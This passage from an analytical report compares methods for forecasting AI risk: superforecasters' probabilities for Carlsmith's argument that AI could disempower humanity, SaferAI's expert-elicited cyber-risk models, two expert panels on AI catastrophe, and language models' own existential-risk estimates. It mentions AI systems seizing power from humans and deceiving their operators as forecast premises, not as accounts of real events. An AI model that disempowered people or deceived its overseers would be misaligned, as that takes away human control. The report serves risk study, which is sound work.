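| Catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Stated total | 0.15% | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| Product of each person's premises | 0.02% | 0.2% |

The median total for the others is a range because three of them didn't give a single number. One answered "less than 1%", and another gave both 20% and around 0%.

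The AI experts gave higher probabilities to the first three premises, including that people could build powerful planning systems by 2070 and that these would be hard to align. But they thought it much less likely that the systems would cause a trillion dollars of damage, or that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. Their final estimates were therefore slightly lower than those of the other superforecasters, and about a tenth as high if we instead multiply each person's probabilities for the six premises.

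The last premise is largely a question of values. Carlsmith notes that someone could believe AI systems will take power from humanity and still be optimistic about the future those systems would create. Without this premise, the median product is 0.08% for the AI experts and 0.23% for the others, so the groups differ by a factor of three instead of ten. More than half of the gap, in log-odds, therefore comes from this premise, where a good forecasting record is of little use.

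The groups are so small that all of these gaps could be due to chance. Even the largest, on the last premise, isn't very surprising among six comparisons. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that knowing about AI makes a skilled forecaster more worried. In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists put the risk of extinction from AI eight times as high as superforecasters did. If AI expertise alone explained that difference, the superforecasters with AI expertise should have given higher totals here than their colleagues.

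Other reasons may explain why they didn't. Good Judgment relied on people to identify themselves as experts, and these experts may have known more about machine learning than about AI safety. All 21 people had been asked to review the same long report, so the groups may have differed less in their knowledge of the arguments for AI risk than their labels suggest.

The AI experts disagreed with each other more than the other superforecasters did. Three of the ten gave totals of 0.00001% or less, and another three gave 5% or more. None of the other superforecasters gave a definite total below 0.1%, although the three who didn't give a single number had premises that imply less. We would expect this wider spread if the experts' beliefs were more tightly connected, but Good Judgment didn't measure that, and the same spread would appear if a few people were willing to write down very small numbers.

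### More evidence on the multi-stage objection

The superforecasters' answers provide another test of whether people avoid high probabilities. They gave a premise 95% or more in 20 answers, about one in six, so they were not generally reluctant to do so. But 16 of those answers were about incentives or catastrophe, and none were about disempowerment, where a very high figure would have raised the total most. They may have been unable to imagine a world in which the first four premises were already true, or they may have had good reasons to expect people to regain control.

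Of the 18 superforecasters who gave a single number for the total, 13 gave roughly the product of the probabilities they assigned to the premises, four gave a higher total, and one gave a lower one. The largest differences were among the AI experts. One gave premise probabilities that multiply to 0.007% but a total of 5%, and another gave probabilities that multiply to 0.4% but a total of 15%. These are two of the three highest totals in the expert group, though anyone who saw only the premise probabilities would take both people for sceptics.

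Rounding or an allowance for unusual scenarios doesn't explain a difference that large. The two experts may have believed their direct estimates and filled in the premises carelessly, misunderstood a premise, or had in mind other ways for AI to cause a catastrophe. Good Judgment asked the superforecasters whether their direct estimates differed from the products of their premise probabilities, and in which direction. An interviewer would also need to ask people which of the two figures they stood by after seeing both.

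### After the team discussion

After the individual reviews, Good Judgment put the questions on a platform where the superforecasters could challenge each other's reasoning. Others joined in, and everyone could update their forecasts in May 2023.

| | Median when working alone, 2022 | Median after discussion, 2023 | Carlsmith, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 67.5% | 80% | 65% |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% | 80% |
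| Alignment difficulty | 50% | 58% | 40% |
| High-impact failures | 30% | 25% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% | 40% |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% | 95% |
| Product of the figures above | 0.9% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Stated total | 0.3% | 1% | 5% |

The group ended up with a combined probability for the first three premises that was twice Carlsmith's, and one for the last three that was about a fiftieth of his. It was more confident than Carlsmith that people would be able to build systems that are hard to control, but expected much less harm from them. The two sides in the 2023 project had disagreed in much the same way.

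After the discussion, the group's medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, but its median total was 1%. This difference may reflect the multi-stage bias, but medians can also produce one when every individual is consistent. Suppose three people estimate two premises. One gives 80% and 20%, another gives 20% and 80%, and the last gives 20% for both. Their totals are 16%, 16% and 4%, so the median total is 16%. The median for each premise is 20%, and these multiply to 4%. If the last person had given 80% for both premises, the medians would have multiplied to 64%, while the median total would still have been 16%.

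The difference was reversed when the superforecasters worked alone. The product of their medians was then 0.9%, three times their median total of 0.3%. Comparing a group's medians with its median total is therefore a poor test of the objection, which is about how each person reasons. A proper test requires each person's premises and total from the final round.

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters a shorter question. If artificial general intelligence exists by 2070, how likely is it that humanity will go extinct, or have its future potential drastically reduced, by 2200 because people lost control of it? Their median answer was 6%. Their 1% estimate for Carlsmith's argument rises to about 1.3% if we assume the first premise is true, so their answer to the shorter question was almost five times as high.

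The shorter question had one step instead of five, as Soares would recommend, but it also allowed 130 more years for a catastrophe and required artificial general intelligence, which the superforecasters considered harder to build than the systems in Carlsmith's first premise. They gave artificial general intelligence a 40% chance by 2070, compared with 80% for Carlsmith's systems. To measure the effect of the steps alone, Good Judgment could have asked a random half of the group the short question about Carlsmith's systems, with a deadline of 2070, and the other half only the six premises.

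## Cyber-risk models built from many small estimates

Carlsmith's reviewers each gave six probabilities. The research organisation SaferAI has applied the same approach in much more detail to cyberattacks, where estimates can draw on past cases. In its main study, experts gave about 50 estimates each for one type of attack, then revised them after a discussion. They all worked from the same model, so their disagreements didn't arise from some experts thinking of more steps than others. They still disagreed, especially about how many attacks there would be and how much damage each would do. Nobody has yet tested whether combining so many small estimates gives a more accurate total than asking for the total directly.

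### From a scenario to a yearly loss

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) describes six steps for estimating how much AI adds to a risk. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), applies these steps.

The researchers first chose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Their categories allow about 560 combinations. They kept nine, mostly because these attacks have been common, are realistic and seem likely to change with AI.

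In the second step, they split each scenario into parameters, the separate numbers that someone has to estimate. Four of these multiply to give the expected damage per year:

damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They then split the chance of success into a probability for each stage an attacker has to complete. They take the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' objectives into 14 types. Each stage's probability is conditional on the previous stage succeeding, much as in Carlsmith's argument.

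The third step is to set a baseline by giving every parameter a value for a world where attackers get no real help from AI. The values come from incident reports, crime statistics and case studies, and a cybersecurity expert reviews them. To test whether such a review catches mistakes, Murray and colleagues gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. That is encouraging, but they tested only one person, and they still worry that reviewers who see a finished model will stay too close to its numbers.

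The fourth step is to choose indicators of what an AI system can do. The researchers mainly use two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of security puzzles and measures each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench uses real software flaws.

In the fifth step, experts connect the indicators to the parameters. For each of about five tasks of increasing difficulty, they suppose that it is the hardest task an AI system can reliably solve, then estimate what the parameter would be if attackers had that system. Finally, a computer draws a random value for each parameter from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a range of possible yearly losses.

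Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 groups each attempt five attacks a year, 10% of the attempts succeed and each success does $300,000 of damage. The expected damage is $30 million a year. If AI doubles the success rate and increases the number of attempts by 50%, the damage rises to $90 million, and the model shows how much each change contributed.

### The IDEA protocol

For the fifth step, the researchers followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2017) explain in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*. Experts first study the evidence and answer alone. They then see each other's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, sharing evidence, questioning each other's reasoning and checking whether everyone has understood the question in the same way. They don't have to agree.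 Afterwards each expert gives a second, private answer, and the organisers combine these mathematically.

For every parameter, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. For example, an expert might say that a stage's chance of success is between 30% and 60%, most likely 45%, and be 80% confident in that range. Another expert who gives the same three figures but is only 50% confident is much less certain about the stage's chance of success. Experts choose their own confidence level because they seem to be less overconfident this way than when everyone is asked for the same level, such as a 90% range.

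*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a case study in natural resource management, adds that the discussions can reveal alternative causal models that need further investigation. The estimates alone don't show whether two experts gave the same number for different reasons, or different numbers because they pictured different chains of events.

### Fifty answers from nine experts

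SaferAI first tried the protocol on a single stage of an attack. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, invited twenty specialists to a two-hour online workshop, and seven answered every question. Participants had 15 minutes per task, including five for discussion. The experts thought that the AI systems of the time would raise the chance of success from a baseline of 25% to 30–35%, and that a system able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. Their estimates varied widely, and the researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question.

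For the main study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts worked on a scenario in which criminals extort money from a small or medium-sized company. Each round asked every expert for about 50 four-part answers, covering ten parameters with five tasks each. The process can take up to a month of part-time work. The researchers could do this for only one of the nine scenarios, and used language models to estimate the parameters of the other eight.

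They checked whether experts gave wider ranges on questions where their best guess was further from the group's average. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two always increase together and 0 if they are unrelated. Individual experts' correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. So some experts tended to be less certain when they disagreed with the others, while at least one was about equally certain either way.

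A low score doesn't necessarily mean that an expert's estimates are bad. The researchers' reasoning depends on all the experts having the same information, which may not be true of nine people in a field where few know both AI and cybersecurity well. Someone who knows something the others don't can reasonably be confident in an unusual estimate. The score also doesn't measure accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong.

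The researchers found two odd sets of answers. One expert gave a value only a third as large as the baseline, which would mean that AI makes attackers much less dangerous. This expert had probably overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks, from the easiest to the hardest. This could be carelessness or a considered opinion, since someone who thinks a parameter depends on criminals' reputations or on how victims respond wouldn't expect a more capable AI system to change it. Readers can tell these cases apart only from the written reasons that experts gave with their estimates.

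### Why quantities varied more than probabilities

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks got harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same.

This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. If a stage already succeeds 60% of the time, even perfect AI assistance can raise that by a factor of only 1.7. The number of attackers has no such limit, so one expert can expect it to stay the same while another expects it to increase tenfold.

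Small probabilities can still differ by large factors despite this limit. In the 2023 project, the sceptics' probabilities of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of up to 20,000. Estimates of AI catastrophe can therefore vary as widely as the quantities in a cyber model. The experts' closer agreement on probabilities here is not a good reason to expect similar agreement about extinction.

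The experts also had real disagreements about how AI would change cybercrime. Some thought it would bring in few new attackers, because the hardest part of joining an established criminal group isn't technical. Others expected newcomers to work without such a group. They also disagreed about whether criminals would use the time AI saved them to attack more often, since more attacks could attract attention.

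One of the experts' largest disagreements about probabilities was over whether the victim would pay. Some doubted that an AI system that is good at programming would also be good at negotiating. They argued that earlier systems' abilities tended to improve together because they came mostly from general training, but that newer training focuses more on technical subjects. After seeing an AI system solve a hard programming task, an expert who thinks AI's abilities still improve together should raise every parameter, while one who doesn't should raise mainly the technical ones.

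People given the same list of steps can still have different models. They can disagree about how the steps are connected, and Murray and colleagues note that they may imagine different ways of completing the same step. If they do, multiplying their combined answers may produce an overall estimate that doesn't match any coherent scenario.

### How errors in the parts affect the total

When the errors in separate estimates are independent, some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel out. When they have a common cause, they tend to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose each part of a product is typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, meaning that the logarithm of its error has a standard deviation of ln 2. If there are *n* parts and the correlation between any two of these logarithms is *r*, the total is typically wrong by a factor of

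2^√(*n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*))

| Number of parts | Independent errors (*r* = 0) | Partly correlated (*r* = 0.5) | Fully correlated (*r* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| 10 | 9 | about 170 | about 1,000 |

The extortion scenario has ten parameters. With that many, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors makes the typical error about 19 times as large as it would be if the errors were independent. Real errors would be smaller for parameters close to 100%, but correlation would still make the typical error larger.

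Correlation between the estimates can also change the average. Suppose AI is equally likely to help attackers a little or a lot. If it helps a little, there are 100 attacks, 10% succeed and each success costs $1 million, for a total of $10 million. If it helps a lot, there are 300 attacks, 30% succeed and each success costs $3 million, for a total of $270 million. The expected damage is the average of the two totals, $140 million. Someone who averages each estimate separately gets 200 attacks, a 20% success rate and $2 million per success, which multiply to $80 million. This method can instead overestimate the damage if defences improve as attacks increase.

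Murray and colleagues deal with part of this problem. Each run of the simulation takes all its parameters from a single expert, so an expert who gives high answers throughout produces some very high totals. Mixing different experts' answers within a run would hide this. The questions also specify how capable the AI system is, which removes one common cause of error, but an expert may still overestimate how much those capabilities would help at every stage of a real attack. The model also doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although Murray and colleagues point out that more people would probably attack if success were more likely.

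The specialists at the 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling had the same concern. Jackson and colleagues write that treating parameters as independent is rarely justified, because an AI system that is useful for one stage of an attack will probably be useful for others. Estimating how the parameters depend on each other requires more numbers, but these may be too uncertain to improve the model.

### Narrow questions or direct ones

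In an online discussion of these models, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger said he would expect better estimates from describing an AI system to cybersecurity experts and asking how much damage it would do in a year. Jakub Krys, who worked on the models at SaferAI, replied that experts in its workshops had found narrower questions easier to reason about and had reached consensus on them more easily.

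Roger objected mainly that the models leave out considerations that could each change the total enormously. If attacks become very profitable, criminals will put more effort into them. Defenders who lose a lot of money will improve their security, the easiest targets will run out, and governments may step in. An expert who answers a direct question can take all of this into account, even if they can't put a number on each part. Roger still wanted experts to explain their answers, using explicit models if they found that useful, so that others could check the reasoning.

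Krys agreed that the models' biggest weakness was probably that they are static, but wasn't convinced that a direct question would solve this. Experts often interpret even narrow questions differently, and with a broad question they might imagine completely different scenarios without saying so. A single total also doesn't show which part of an attack AI helps most, which defenders need to know. Krys mentioned a textbook that cites three studies from 1988 to 1996 in favour of detailed questions, but acknowledged that the studies might not apply to this kind of model.

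Roger thought agreement among experts was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every part but disagree about the total, some of them must reject the way the organisers combined the parts, and asking only about the parts would hide that disagreement. Krys thought some disagreement about totals might come from people imagining different scenarios, and that narrow questions can reduce this problem. But Krys accepted that a range of interpretations might be useful, because averaging over them reflects uncertainty about what will happen.

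Experts can find a question easy, or agree on its answer, and still answer it inaccurately. The formula above shows roughly how much more accurate the narrow answers would have to be for their product to match a direct estimate. Suppose a direct estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten. A product of ten estimates with independent errors is equally accurate if each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of about two. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, each estimate can typically be wrong by only about 36%. Narrow questions may well be easier to answer accurately, but perhaps not by that much.

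Murray and colleagues also recognise that splitting a step can make an estimate worse. People often have a sense of how frequently something succeeds without knowing all the ways it can be done, and a list of specific ways will leave some out. This resembles the pruned fault trees, where people who saw fewer possible causes gave a lower probability of any failure. The researchers therefore avoid splitting a step when there are data on its outcomes but not on the methods used.

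### An experiment that could decide it

A fair test would need totals that researchers can check. One source is uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it. SaferAI hopes to record predictions before such studies. In authorised exercises on practice networks, organisers could also measure how often teams complete each stage and how often they complete the whole attack.

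The organisers could randomly divide cybersecurity experts into three groups and give each the same information and time. One group would directly estimate the teams' overall success rate. Another would estimate the chance of success at each stage of the organisers' model, and the organisers would multiply the answers. The third group would build their own models before estimating the overall rate. The organisers would then compare all the estimates with the results.

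The products should be closer to the truth than the direct estimates if Krys is right, and further away if Roger is. Experts might also estimate the stages well but get a poor total, in which case the problem would be how the organisers combined their estimates. If the experts with their own models did best, this would suggest that detail helps most when people choose it themselves. The experiment would need many exercises with different AI systems and targets, because a surprising result in a single exercise would affect everyone's score in the same way.

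These exercises would leave out most of what worries Roger, because criminals and defenders wouldn't have a year to react to each other. The same groups should therefore also forecast real figures for the following year, such as the number of extortion attacks that insurers record, though this would be a noisier test because many victims keep attacks secret. The organisers would also have to ask everyone for the same statistic, either the median total or the mean total. Roger's question was about the median, while SaferAI's headline comparisons use the mean, and in the experts' answers about extortion the mean was above the 75th percentile.

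### What experts can't supply

Even the best question won't help much if experts have little to base an answer on. Participants in the 2026 workshop said that experts struggle to make informed judgments without earlier data to calibrate against. Jackson and colleagues suggest that researchers rely on experts partly because current tests of AI systems don't measure real-world harm. Expert estimates can fill that gap, but they don't remove the uncertainty, which becomes part of the experts' opinions.

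The participants also doubted that more detailed models are worth building when data are this scarce, because the results can look precise while depending heavily on weak assumptions. Many models may also underestimate the total risk, since they cover only some of the possible scenarios. Murray and Krys co-wrote the paper, so these doubts don't come only from people who dislike the approach. The participants favoured comparing several imperfect models. If the same safeguards come out as most helpful across the models, that is useful even when the estimates of total risk are far apart.

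Experts have even less evidence for estimating the risk that people will lose control of AI. A baseline without AI makes little sense for that risk, and there are no past cases from which to estimate the stages. Krys said SaferAI was taking a very different, more qualitative approach to loss of control.

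## Two expert panels that asked about catastrophe in different ways

The cyber models combine many small estimates, whereas two recent panels asked experts about catastrophe more directly. The two panels' answers seem impossible to reconcile. On a panel run by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, and the highest estimate was 21.5%. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. The gap between 21.5% and 0.3% is 4.5 in log-odds, nearly as large as the gap between the worried group and the sceptics in the 2023 project.

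Much of the difference between the two panels' estimates probably comes from what each panel meant by a catastrophe. When the Institute's experts considered a much smaller disaster, their answers were close to the MIT panel's.

### How each panel worked

The MIT researchers used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously and can revise their answers over several rounds after seeing the group's responses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 272 specialists in AI risk, each of whom had worked on the subject for at least two years or made at least three research contributions to it. They rated only those of the 24 risks in which they said they had expertise. For each one, they divided 100 points between five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They then saw other experts' comments and histograms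 of the group's answers, and could change their own answers in two further rounds.

The Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answers a new set of forecasting questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part. The Institute pays respondents and gives prizes for accuracy, though no one will be able to check a forecast about 2050 for decades.

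| | MIT Delphi study | LEAP's catastrophe question |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | September to November 2025 | May to June 2026 |
| Deaths needed | Over 1 million | Over 10% of humanity within five years |
| Other harms that count | Losses of $100 billion or more, or severe intangible harm | None |
| Subject of each question | One of 24 risks | Any catastrophe caused by AI |
| Assumed policy | No additional safeguards against AI risks | None specified for the overall estimate |
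| Answer | Points for five levels of harm | A probability for each date |
| Feedback | After the first and second rounds | No second round |
| Published figure | Mean | Median |

LEAP's overall medians are 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which compares them with language models' forecasts of similar events.

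### What counted as a catastrophe

Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, so LEAP's threshold for deaths is roughly 800 times the Delphi study's. The Delphi scale also covers ten areas of harm, only one of which is physical injury and death. An outcome could count as catastrophic because of "authoritarian lock-in", a total surveillance state, or a world where people can no longer tell what is true.

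The financial threshold is much easier to reach than a million deaths. Carlsmith points out that $100 billion is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina alone. The scale also allows losses to add up across separate events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the FBI counted nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Five years at that rate would exceed $100 billion, although AI would be responsible for only part of the total. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks may already do more damage than that.

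They also acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equally severe. Authoritarian lock-in, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Two experts who both assigned 20% to a risk could have been thinking of very different disasters.

Reading these figures as the chance of mass death is therefore a mistake. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gave a one in five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do "mass harm that could kill millions", but that sentence didn't mention that financial losses would also count. The distinction also matters for policy, because MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most risk-governance frameworks would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. That claim is easier to accept if the catastrophe is a million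 deaths than if it is a financial loss the size of a bad hurricane's.

### The same experts on a smaller disaster

LEAP also asked about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, compared with 2% for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The two answers, from the same panel in the same survey, differ by 4.4 in log-odds.

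If such an event happens by 2050, the median expert gives it a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying 62% by 25% gives about 15%, which is close to the Delphi figures for the most serious risks. This estimate is rough, because the product of two medians needn't equal the median of the experts' individual products. The Forecasting Research Institute also doesn't make it completely clear that the one-in-four figure is conditional on the event happening by 2050. If the figure isn't conditional, the estimate for 2031 is 25%. The Delphi study's highest figure, 21.5%, lies between 15% and 25%.

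Asking about different events could therefore explain the whole gap between the panels. But LEAP's smaller disaster still differs from the Delphi study's catastrophe. Fifty deaths are far more likely than a million, and the Delphi study also counts intangible harms that LEAP leaves out. Nobody has asked both panels the same question, so the close match between their estimates may be partly coincidence.

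### Other reasons for the gap

The published figures also differ because one is a mean and the other is a median. If seven of ten experts answered 1% and three answered 70%, the mean would be 21.7% and the median 1%. A mean of 21.5% is compatible with any median from zero to 43%. Saeri and colleagues say their experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were, so a large gap between the mean and median is plausible. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the mean estimates for extinction were 0.8 to 1.3 log-odds higher than the medians. The Delphi data are public, so anyone can calculate the medians for the 24 risks.

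The Delphi figures assume that governments and companies take no further measures against AI risks. When the experts assumed "pragmatic" measures instead, their mean estimate for the highest-rated risk, dangerous capabilities, fell from 21.5% to 12%. All 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and five had more than 10%.

The Delphi experts may also have expected faster progress in AI. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Rapid progress means that AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. In an earlier wave, these experts gave an average 23% chance that LEAP's panellists would choose the rapid scenario in 2030. If that is taken as the chance of rapid progress, multiplying it by the 1% risk gives 0.23%, so most of the overall 0.3% seems to come from the rapid scenario.

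The panel may underestimate progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a test of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. If LEAP's experts had been sure of rapid progress, their estimate for 2030 would have been about three times as high, but still far below 21.5%.

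Finally, the Delphi experts may have been more worried to begin with. They specialise in AI risk, some nominated themselves, and each rated only risks they knew about. The closest comparison is the 2022 tournament, where AI specialists and superforecasters differed by 1.8 in log-odds on the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

| Possible reason for the gap | Size in log-odds | Where the size comes from |
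|---|---|---|
| A lower threshold for harm | 4.1 to 4.7 | LEAP's two questions |
| A more worried panel | 1.8 | The 2022 tournament |
| Expecting rapid AI progress | 1.2 | LEAP's scenarios |
| Means instead of medians | 0.8 to 1.3 | AI Impacts' survey |
| No additional safeguards | 0.7 | The Delphi study's scenarios |

Together, these come to about twice the gap of 4.5, so they can't all apply in full. Several come from other groups or questions, and they may overlap. For instance, a few very worried people raise a mean much more than a median, so the effect of the panel's membership depends partly on which of the two the researchers report. The published figures aren't detailed enough to divide the gap more exactly.

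They also don't show how much the answer format mattered. Someone with no clear view might spread the points evenly, giving 20 to catastrophe. This can't be the whole explanation, because an even spread would give an average severity of 3 on the five-level scale, and the five most severe risks averaged between 3.44 and 3.49. People may also use only whole points, which rules out any probability between 0% and 1%. The effect of the feedback is unknown too, because every expert who stayed in the study received it.

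### Adding up the 24 risks

The Delphi study's figure for dangerous capabilities alone is about 70 times LEAP's figure for all AI catastrophes, so the gap doesn't come from adding up the study's 24 risks. Combining them into one probability would have given at least 21.5% and widened the gap. Asking about each risk separately could still have raised the individual figures through unpacking.

The 24 figures can't be added to get a combined probability, because the eighteen risks at 10% or more already add up to at least 180%. The sum is the expected number of risks that turn out catastrophic, and one disaster could count as several. Suppose companies race to release an AI system, regulators fail to stop them, and the system helps someone make a biological weapon that kills two million people. That disaster could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities,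 and weapons and cyberattacks.

To see how much the overlap matters, suppose that 18 risks each have a chance of exactly 10%. If they are independent, the chance that at least one turns out catastrophic is

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If the risks always happen together, their combined probability is only 10%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about the combined probability, and they warn that the risks are probably correlated. Different people also rated different risks, with 163 rating a lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 rating environmental harm. Even with the right correlations, a calculation from the means wouldn't necessarily represent any one person's view.

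### Differences by expertise

In LEAP, the median estimate of the probability of the smaller AI disaster by 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. In log-odds, the experts were 0.4 below the superforecasters and 1.1 above the public. Both differences are much smaller than the 4.4 gap between the experts' answers about the two disasters.

The superforecasters gave a higher estimate even though they had been much less worried than AI specialists about catastrophe and extinction in the 2022 tournament. They may think that serious accidents and attacks are likely but doubt that AI will kill a large part of humanity. The public's lower estimate fits its lower expectations of AI in general. For example, the public gave AI a 22% chance of being at least as important as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution by 2040, while the experts gave it 32%.

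The Forecasting Research Institute's summary doesn't break the catastrophe estimates down by group or profession. In LEAP's first three waves, which were mostly about AI progress and adoption, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts. People with ties to effective altruism made up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited, and weighting the answers to correct for this made little difference. These results may not apply to catastrophe, since people can agree about what AI will be able to do and still disagree about what happens next, as the two groups in the 2023 project did.

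These comparisons give limited support to the idea that the question affects estimates more than the respondents' expertise does. LEAP changed the event as well as the wording, and anyone should give a higher probability to 50 deaths than to 800 million. To measure the effect of the question's form alone, the organisers could describe the same event to everyone, then ask a random half for a direct probability and the rest to divide points between levels of harm. Neither panel did this. The best evidence on form is still the Institute's earlier test on the public, where examples of rare events and a "1 in X" format moved the median probability of extinction by about 13 in log-odds.

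The Delphi study can't show whether people who know a risk well consider it more likely, because people without that expertise didn't rate it. Everyone also named the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27%, and also ranked near the top for severity. Overreliance on AI came eighth for concern but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may seem more prominent to people who don't specialise in them, or that the severity scale misses part of what worries people.

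The public data might allow a more direct test of this report's main question, by checking whether experts who claimed expertise in more risks gave higher probabilities of catastrophe for the same risk. On average, the experts claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 risks. The number of risks a person knows about is a crude measure of how detailed their model is, because it doesn't capture how they connect those risks. People who claim broad expertise may also just be more confident, or may have studied many risks because they were already worried.

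## Language models as stand-ins for experts

People who have thought longer about AI risk also differ from other people in what they know, whom they talk to and how worried they were to begin with, which makes the effect of the extra thought hard to separate. With a language model, the amount of reasoning can be varied alone by having it answer the same question once immediately and once after writing out a long chain of reasoning. The extra reasoning has almost no effect on its estimate of existential risk. Expert panels simulated by language models also come close to human panels on some questions about cyberattacks. However, neither result is strong evidence about people.

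### One question, 241 language models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers a question taken word for word from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Kauk used the version that named only "future AI advances" as the cause of extinction or permanent disempowerment and set no deadline. Kauk also asked each model for a 90% confidence range for the probability, the most likely cause from a list of four, and an explanation of up to 150 words. The models could not search the web. Kauk asked everything five times and averaged the answers.

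| | 241 language models, 2026 | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation, in percentage points | 4.6 | 23.0 |

The language models' estimates varied far less than the researchers' did, but the 241 models are not independent sources, because developers train them on much of the same text, including news reports of surveys like this one. The explanations in 18% of the answers mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk concludes that the 10% estimate is unlikely to be an independent judgment.

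The two groups also saw different questionnaires, even though the question was the same. Kauk's prompt described the four possible causes, with examples such as engineered pathogens, automated warfare and AI systems that deceive their operators, but had no similar list of ways to prevent a catastrophe. From the experiments on unpacking, we would expect this to raise estimates, which may partly explain why the language models' median was twice the researchers'.

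Newer language models didn't give clearly higher estimates than older ones, but their estimates varied less. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among those released since. Estimates differed more with price than with release date. In Kauk's analysis, a typical model's estimate rises from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) to 13.2% at $16. That increase is 0.7 in log-odds, as large as the effect of changing a few words in AI Impacts' question. More expensive models tend to be more capable, but developers may also train them differently.

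Language models from Chinese developers estimated 25% higher odds than American ones, which would turn a probability of 10% into about 12%. This difference is less certain, because a joint test of all the regions couldn't rule out chance.

### What more reasoning changed

Kauk could ask 168 of the language models at two or more levels of reasoning. The odds they gave were 5% higher with no reasoning than with medium reasoning, and 7% higher with maximum reasoning than with medium, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Differences of this size would raise a 10% estimate at the medium level to 10.4% and 10.6%.

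Language models that reasoned for longer gave wider ranges, mostly because the top of the range rose, while their best guesses stayed the same. Compared with the medium reasoning level, the top was 1.5 percentage points lower without reasoning and 2.7 points higher at the maximum level, and the bottom was half a point higher without reasoning. Kauk found the same pattern when measuring reasoning by the number of tokens instead of the setting.

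The sceptics in the 2023 project also thought for a long time and barely changed their estimates. But unlike a person new to the subject, a language model that answers immediately has already been trained on the arguments, and in this study it had just received a list of causes. The comparison therefore shows the effect of changing the time spent thinking while the available knowledge stays the same.

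Longer reasoning also doesn't necessarily describe the risk in more detail. A language model could use the extra tokens to connect several pathways to catastrophe, or to repeat one familiar argument and check the format of its answer. Kauk didn't analyse the reasoning, so we don't know whether longer reasoning contained more pathways.

### A dashboard with deadlines

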